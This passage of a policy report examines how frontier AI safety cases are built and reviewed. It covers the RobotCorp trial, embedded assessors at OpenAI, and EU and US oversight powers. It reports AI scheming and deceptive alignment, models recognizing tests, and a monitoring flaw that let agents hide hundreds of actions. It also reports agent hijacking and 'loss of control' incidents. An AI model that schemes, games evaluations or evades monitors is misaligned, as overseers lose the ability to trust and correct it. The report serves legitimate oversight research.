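The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to see, which is likely when the reviewers have the same training. The estimate still gives the decision-maker more information than a statement that two experts read the document. The method requires reviewers to write down their concerns before talking to each other, as the DeepMind team did.

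### What frontier AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to follow established practice, in which a safety case covers a system from early design until it goes out of use. Some AI researchers propose separate safety cases for earlier stages, such as initial training, but Feakins and colleagues object that decisions at one stage affect the others. For example, removing weapons-related material from the training data changes how much a filter has to do after release, and a reviewer who sees only the filter can't judge whether it is enough.

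They also find elements missing from the arguments:

- Some claims rest directly on test results, without an explanation of why the results support the claim. They give an example from the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues.
- Many safety cases consider only catastrophes. It is then unclear whether a fault that does minor damage today counts as a hazard, or only becomes one when it could cost billions.
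- AI has few industry standards from which to derive detailed safety requirements.

Established practice also includes a hazard log, a running list of dangers and the actions meant to reduce them. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are well placed to keep one, because they already publish test results and accounts of possible risks.

In established practice, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the risk that remains after controls are in place. This makes it harder for an organization to accept a risk just because everyone assumed someone else had approved it.

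Feakins and colleagues recognize that the usual combination of probability and severity breaks down if a release has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, because the severity seems infinite. They suggest ALARP helps, but it doesn't help by itself. If a harm is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is worth any finite cost, so no safeguard is ever grossly disproportionate and the developer can never stop adding them. The reviewer needs either a finite value for the harm or a separate limit on its probability.

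The case study covers two hazards. One is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The top-level claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. For each hazard, the argument lists controls during development, at deployment and afterward, and gives evidence for each control.

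They also sketch how a developer might reduce the weapons risk. The training data is too large for the developer to remove all the dangerous knowledge in it, so the developer trains the model on human ratings of its answers to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Because this is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including the risk that training on human ratings makes the model more likely to flatter its users.

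Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, in which training a model to reason about rules reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A reviewer would ask what the 1% measures. If it is the share of tasks in which the model schemes, an agent that does 10,000 tasks at that rate would scheme in about 100 of them. The reviewer would also ask whether the model had learned to behave well or to recognize the tests.

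The case study improves on a list of test results because it connects each control to a hazard and to a stage of the model's lifecycle. But it covers only two of many hazards and sets no acceptance criterion for either, so a reviewer could use it to find missing evidence but not to approve a release.

### The RobotCorp trial

A reviewer can approve a sound safety case even if the decision-maker doesn't understand it. Barrett and colleagues think this is becoming more likely, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write documents that look coherent even though no person has thought them through. They tested a way to assess the decision-maker's understanding as well as the argument. Four people with backgrounds such as safety engineering and philosophy spent 12 weeks on the trial, with support from a research leader and the method's developer.

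RobotCorp, an invented company, makes robots that share a workspace with people. Its chief executive wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write the robots' software. At first the decision was whether to deploy the agent across the company. The team hoped to rely on DeepMind's safety case, but that case assumed Google's own supervision, which RobotCorp wouldn't get when it bought the model. The team then limited the agent to product developers and added controls. It also changed the decision to a less critical one about whether the head of product development should keep paying for the controls and evidence that a later deployment would need.

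The top claim is that there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that three months of using the agent will cause unacceptable harm. Unacceptable harm means a loss of over $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, at any time in the life of the products. The team divided the allowance among three causes:

1/20,000 (human malice) + 1/40,000 (mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming) = 1/10,000

The sum is right, but the team recorded that nobody had derived the 1 in 10,000. Further down, the draft lets harm through the robots' code use up the whole 1 in 40,000 allowed for scheming, which leaves nothing for scheming that attacks the company's systems directly. The team had not yet divided the allowance between the two, and a reviewer would have to insist that it do so.

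The main controls on the code are human and automated checks before it enters the product, and physical limits on the robots that software can't override. Suppose the agent makes one serious sabotage attempt in the three months, and the physical limits fail to prevent the harm 1 time in 100. If the two layers are independent, the code checks can miss at most 1 attempt in 400 to achieve the 1 in 40,000. By the rule of three, the company would have to plant about 1,200 harmful changes and catch every one to demonstrate that. The trial had no such evidence, and its table of 18 defeaters includes the possibility that several of the checks fail for the same reason.

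To assess the decision-maker, the team chose four things this person must understand: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why the company faces this decision rather than another. For instance, RobotCorp could also speed up its programming by training its engineers or hiring a cheaper firm. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of the four, explain it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and revise it.

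The team wrote tests for these abilities. In one, the decision-maker explains the system to a colleague without notes, and passes if the colleague can describe the dangers and controls correctly. In another, an expert describes six hypothetical changes, such as halving the number of human supervisors, and the decision-maker must predict the effects of at least five correctly or with good reasoning. In a third, the decision-maker must find errors that an expert planted in an analysis.

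Each decision-maker also keeps a register of what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. One decision-maker recorded that they did not understand at all where the 1 in 10,000 figure came from or what a delay would cost, although the decision depended on both. Under the method, a decision-maker with such a gap must fill it, justify relying on someone who does understand, or not make the decision.

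Barrett and colleagues report that the method changed the system, the argument and the decision, and that writing the registers exposed gaps in knowledge even among the people who had built the case. These results are useful, but the team was assessing its own method on an invented company. The team never ran the tests of understanding, so the trial shows that people can write such tests but doesn't show that those who pass make better decisions.

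The trial also showed that customers need AI developers to state the conditions under which safety claims about a model hold. Makers of components for cars and railways do this for their products, and Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do it too. Without that information, every customer has to work out separately how the model might fail.

### When risk and benefit are the only reason for a control

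The RobotCorp team never compared the cost of its controls, including false alarms, with the benefit of using the agent. A reviewer can't skip that comparison when no fixed test or rule requires a control. Suppose the company with the coding agent wants a second engineer to approve every change. The reviewer might ask:

| Question | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happens without the control? | Bad code is dangerous | Named scenarios, with a range for how often each happens and what it costs |
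| How do you know that it works? | The second engineer is experienced | Planted faults that the first engineer missed and the second caught |
| What does it add to the other controls? | It halves the original damage | It halves the damage that remains after the automated checks |
| What does it cost? | The engineer's time | That time, plus the harm done when urgent repairs wait for approval |
| Could something cheaper do the same? | Nobody has looked | A comparison with restricting what the agent can change |
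| What would make you drop it? | Nothing | A rate of catches, a date and a person with the authority to decide |

The reviewer should also check whether the benefit is really the reason for the control. Suppose RobotCorp's existing controls leave a 1 in 1,000 chance every three months of a $10 million loss with no injuries. Reducing that to 1 in 40,000 is worth

(0.001 − 0.000025) × $10 million = $9,750 per quarter

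A full-time reviewer of the agent's code would cost more than that. Even if the company tripled the benefit to favor safety, to about $29,000, it might not cover the salary. If the company hires the reviewer anyway, it must have another reason, such as the chance of deaths or the 1 in 10,000 limit it set for itself. The company should then defend that reason in the safety case, and nobody had yet explained where RobotCorp's limit came from.

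## Who reviews AI safety cases, and with what powers

What a review can achieve depends on the reviewer's access to information, independence (whether the developer can reward or punish them), power to stop or restrict a deployment, and freedom to publish the findings. Hardly anyone who reviews AI systems has all four. A colleague who notices an unexplained figure like RobotCorp's may be able to delay the decision, while an outside researcher may only be able to write about it, and a regulator may have to persuade a judge.

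### Reviewers inside the company

OpenAI documents its reasons for accepting a model's remaining risk, drawing on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group and sometimes on outside experts. The group can also propose changes to the company's governance framework. Material changes go for oversight to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for EU compliance, and to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

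According to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, OpenAI's September guidelines give training runs their own approvers: the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff so that the decision isn't concentrated at one level of management.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than any of these people. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure in 2025. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. Another lets the committee require safeguards or halt a release, even when the release would be allowed under the company's own risk thresholds.

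The committee can therefore impose a control that no threshold requires. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, which gives directors a reason to compare risks with benefits. They may count a delayed medicine against a control, but not lost sales. However, the committee depends largely on what management tells it, and the foundation gains when sales rise because it owns a large stake in the company.

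At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions under the company's scaling policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company, oversee those decisions. The trust can elect a majority of the directors, but this does not give it a veto over each release. An internal team that looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety arguments reviewed the 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.

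METR reviewed the same report from outside. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low but not completely negligible, though it disputed parts of the reasoning. In 2026 it reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 and again disputed some of the supporting claims. One concern was that the model could recognize tests, which weakened the evidence that it was well behaved. Such reviews are more useful than a plain endorsement because they show which parts of the argument need work, even if the conclusion is right. But each review came out after Anthropic had released the model in question, so it could improve only later decisions.

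### Short visits to OpenAI

After the July breach, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they got two days on site at first and six in total. They did not have time to read all the material themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

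CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes another review, which ran from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research, also a safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified the patches.

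OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions. The reviewers had enough access to find real faults, but outsiders who want to rely on OpenAI's monitors still can't check how serious those faults were.

### The agreements of November 16

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organizations, whose staff would work inside the company.

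| Assessor | What it examines | A term that affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Access covers agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
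| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the most detailed assignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. thezvi quotes the four claims that they will assess, which amount to these:

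1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

These would be reasonable top-level claims in a safety case, but the third shows why the terms of access matter. Suppose models made 20 attempts in a year, and Apollo could read a random tenth of the records and recognize any attempt it saw. It would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of finding at least one. If it could read only the records from an agreed period, and all 20 attempts fell outside that period, it would find none.

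OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), it has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavorable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, from the two reports Apollo will publish, but not simply because it dislikes a finding. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

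Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. That is better than silence, but readers can't tell whether the unconfirmed information is a trivial detail or a serious failure.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually open account of the pilot's terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve each team member. Transluce will publicly list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. Giving the committee this report may be the most valuable term, because the committee is the only body that can halt a release and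 the report gives it some evidence that hasn't passed through management.

Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. The company will help OpenAI find and correct problems during training, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire would be a poor choice to judge a safety case that relied on corrections it had helped make.

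### Whether this is "employee-like access"

Transluce, one of the groups assessing OpenAI, writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

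Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The researchers' description of the access matches the assessors' own, though the three have reason to criticize their former employer. Mother Jones does too, because its parent organization has sued OpenAI.

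OpenAI replies that it is giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". It says nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents the program as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. Mowshowitz thinks the program may well satisfy the accord but falls short of Altman's pledge.

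Narrow access can be enough to check a specific claim. A reviewer checking whether a firewall blocks every connection needs access to the firewall but not to the company's Slack messages. Broad access matters for finding problems that the review agreement doesn't list. An assessor who could read internal messages might have seen the significance of OpenAI's May incident before the July breach, while one restricted to agreed questions about one training run probably would not have.

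Mowshowitz identifies a larger gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce hopes to come closer to checking this in early 2027 with a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, that would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026) reported that Apollo thought OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. It quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo might be unable to confirm or reject some of its four claims. Those claims would then remain open, because an inconclusive assessment is not evidence of safety.

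### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other defenses blocked their use. CAISI then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

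Government testers don't depend on the developer for income, and they may know about threats that a company doesn't. But under a voluntary agreement the developer decides what to do about their findings. According to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), OpenAI proposed in June that federal evaluation of the most capable models be mandatory before public release, with the company still deciding whether to deploy.

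### What the EU can order

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, their safety framework and a report on each covered model. In the report, the developer justifies accepting the remaining risk. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office doesn't have to approve it first.

The Commission's powers under the AI Act are stronger, and it has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to do any of three things:

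- comply with its obligations under the Act
- reduce a risk, if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU
- restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it

A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's power to order a reduction in risk is the most relevant to this report. It is separate from the power to enforce the developer's other obligations, so the Commission could apparently order a control that no fixed test requires. Suppose a model passes every test in the developer's framework, but the Commission's experts find that it helps criminals attack hospitals in a way the framework doesn't cover. The Commission could require a filter, but it would have to establish a serious concern. Showing that the filter would do more good than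 harm would not be enough.

### American states

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the attorney general seek penalties if they don't follow it. It doesn't require any official to approve a safety case before a release.

Other state proposals rely on private reviewers. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defense against some lawsuits. Under California's AB 1405, also from 2025, AI auditors would register with a state agency, which would also collect reports of misconduct.

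The usefulness of an audit depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework must pass a company that perfectly follows a weak one. Certifiers check more than this, but if developers can choose among competing certifiers, each certifier has a reason not to be the strictest.

States can also sue after something has gone wrong. In November California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the suit describes the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Florida's attorney general had already asked a court for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails.

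A court considering such an order weighs the harm to each side and the public interest, which resembles comparing risk and cost. But the state must normally also show that it is likely to win on some legal claim, so a judge can't impose a safeguard just because it would be worth having.

### The federal proposals

Under the bill that Anthropic was circulating in October, developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds how a review could lead to a suspension:

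1. The evaluator comes from a registry kept by the Commerce Department. The developer may pay it, but not according to the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent threat must tell the department within 72 hours.
3. The department may ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

The threat must involve a large-scale disaster listed in the bill, such as a cyberattack that could kill more than 50 people. No other department or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

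A judge is more independent than a company committee, and the ban on payment by results removes one conflict of interest. But "imminent" is a hard condition to meet. Suppose a monitor costs $200,000 a year and, like the control in the earlier $1 billion example, prevents $800,000 of expected harm. The monitor is well worth its cost, but a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack is not imminent. The judge can also reportedly only suspend a model, and would therefore have to choose between suspension, which costs far more than the monitor, and doing nothing.

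The US government can already halt a deployment quickly under existing law. Anthropic says that access to two of its models stopped on June 12 because of US export controls and resumed on July 1, after the government lifted the restrictions. But export controls are meant to keep technology from particular foreign users, and they don't require anyone to review a safety case.

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced a broader House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

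### Driverless cars

Regulators already approve the operating limits of one kind of AI system, driverless cars. In California, a company that wants to run them must describe their operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a car may drive itself. It must also certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside those conditions. The Department of Motor Vehicles then decides whether to grant a permit.

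California's Department of Motor Vehicles can tighten limits on driverless cars after granting a company a permit. In August 2023, a driverless Cruise car collided with a fire truck in San Francisco. While the department investigated, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, and Cruise agreed. In October, another Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by a human driver. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them.

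The smaller fleet was an operating limit that no fixed test required. It roughly halved the public's exposure while the department gathered evidence, and it was much less burdensome than a complete ban. In 2025 the department proposed revised rules that extend this approach with partial restrictions, such as limits on fleet size, location or speed. Under these rules, manufacturers would also submit a safety case.

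Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The authorities can approve a vehicle for particular places and circumstances, and later change, suspend or withdraw the approval. The government has aimed to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027. A code of practice for road trials already asks companies to write a safety case and publish a shortened version, though the code is guidance, not law.

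General-purpose AI lacks the detectable boundaries and the human baseline that make this system workable. A car can detect that it has reached the edge of its permitted area and stop, but a chatbot can't reliably tell a security researcher's question from a criminal's. Regulators can also compare a car with human drivers, whose accident rates they know, but no single profession provides a baseline for a model that does thousands of jobs. The method works better for a narrow deployment such as the coding agent, where the company can name the users, tools and network.

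### Who can require a control for its benefits alone

| Reviewer | What it can impose | What it has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safeguards, or a halt to a release | Nothing fixed, but it must decide by the mission |
| Embedded assessors, CAISI and AISI | Nothing | – |
| European Commission | Measures to reduce a risk; restriction or withdrawal | For measures to reduce a risk, a serious and substantiated concern |
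| A federal judge, under Anthropic's draft | Suspension | An imminent threat from the bill's list |
| California's vehicle regulator | Suspension of a permit | That the cars are unsafe to operate |

Only the first of these, a committee that oversees a single company, can clearly require a control because its benefits outweigh its costs. The Commission comes closest among the public authorities, but EU law requires its measures to be proportionate, so it would consider cost as a reason to demand less. Under British safety law, by contrast, a worthwhile reduction in risk is itself the reason to demand more. The American backfit rule is stricter about what a regulator may impose, but even it lets the NRC order a substantial improvement that justifies its cost.

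Outside reviewers of frontier AI can still influence such decisions by publishing their findings, so the terms on redaction matter more than they may appear to. If Apollo reported that a particular monitor would catch most of the attempts that OpenAI now misses, OpenAI would find it awkward not to use that monitor, but could still refuse unless its own committee or the Commission intervened.
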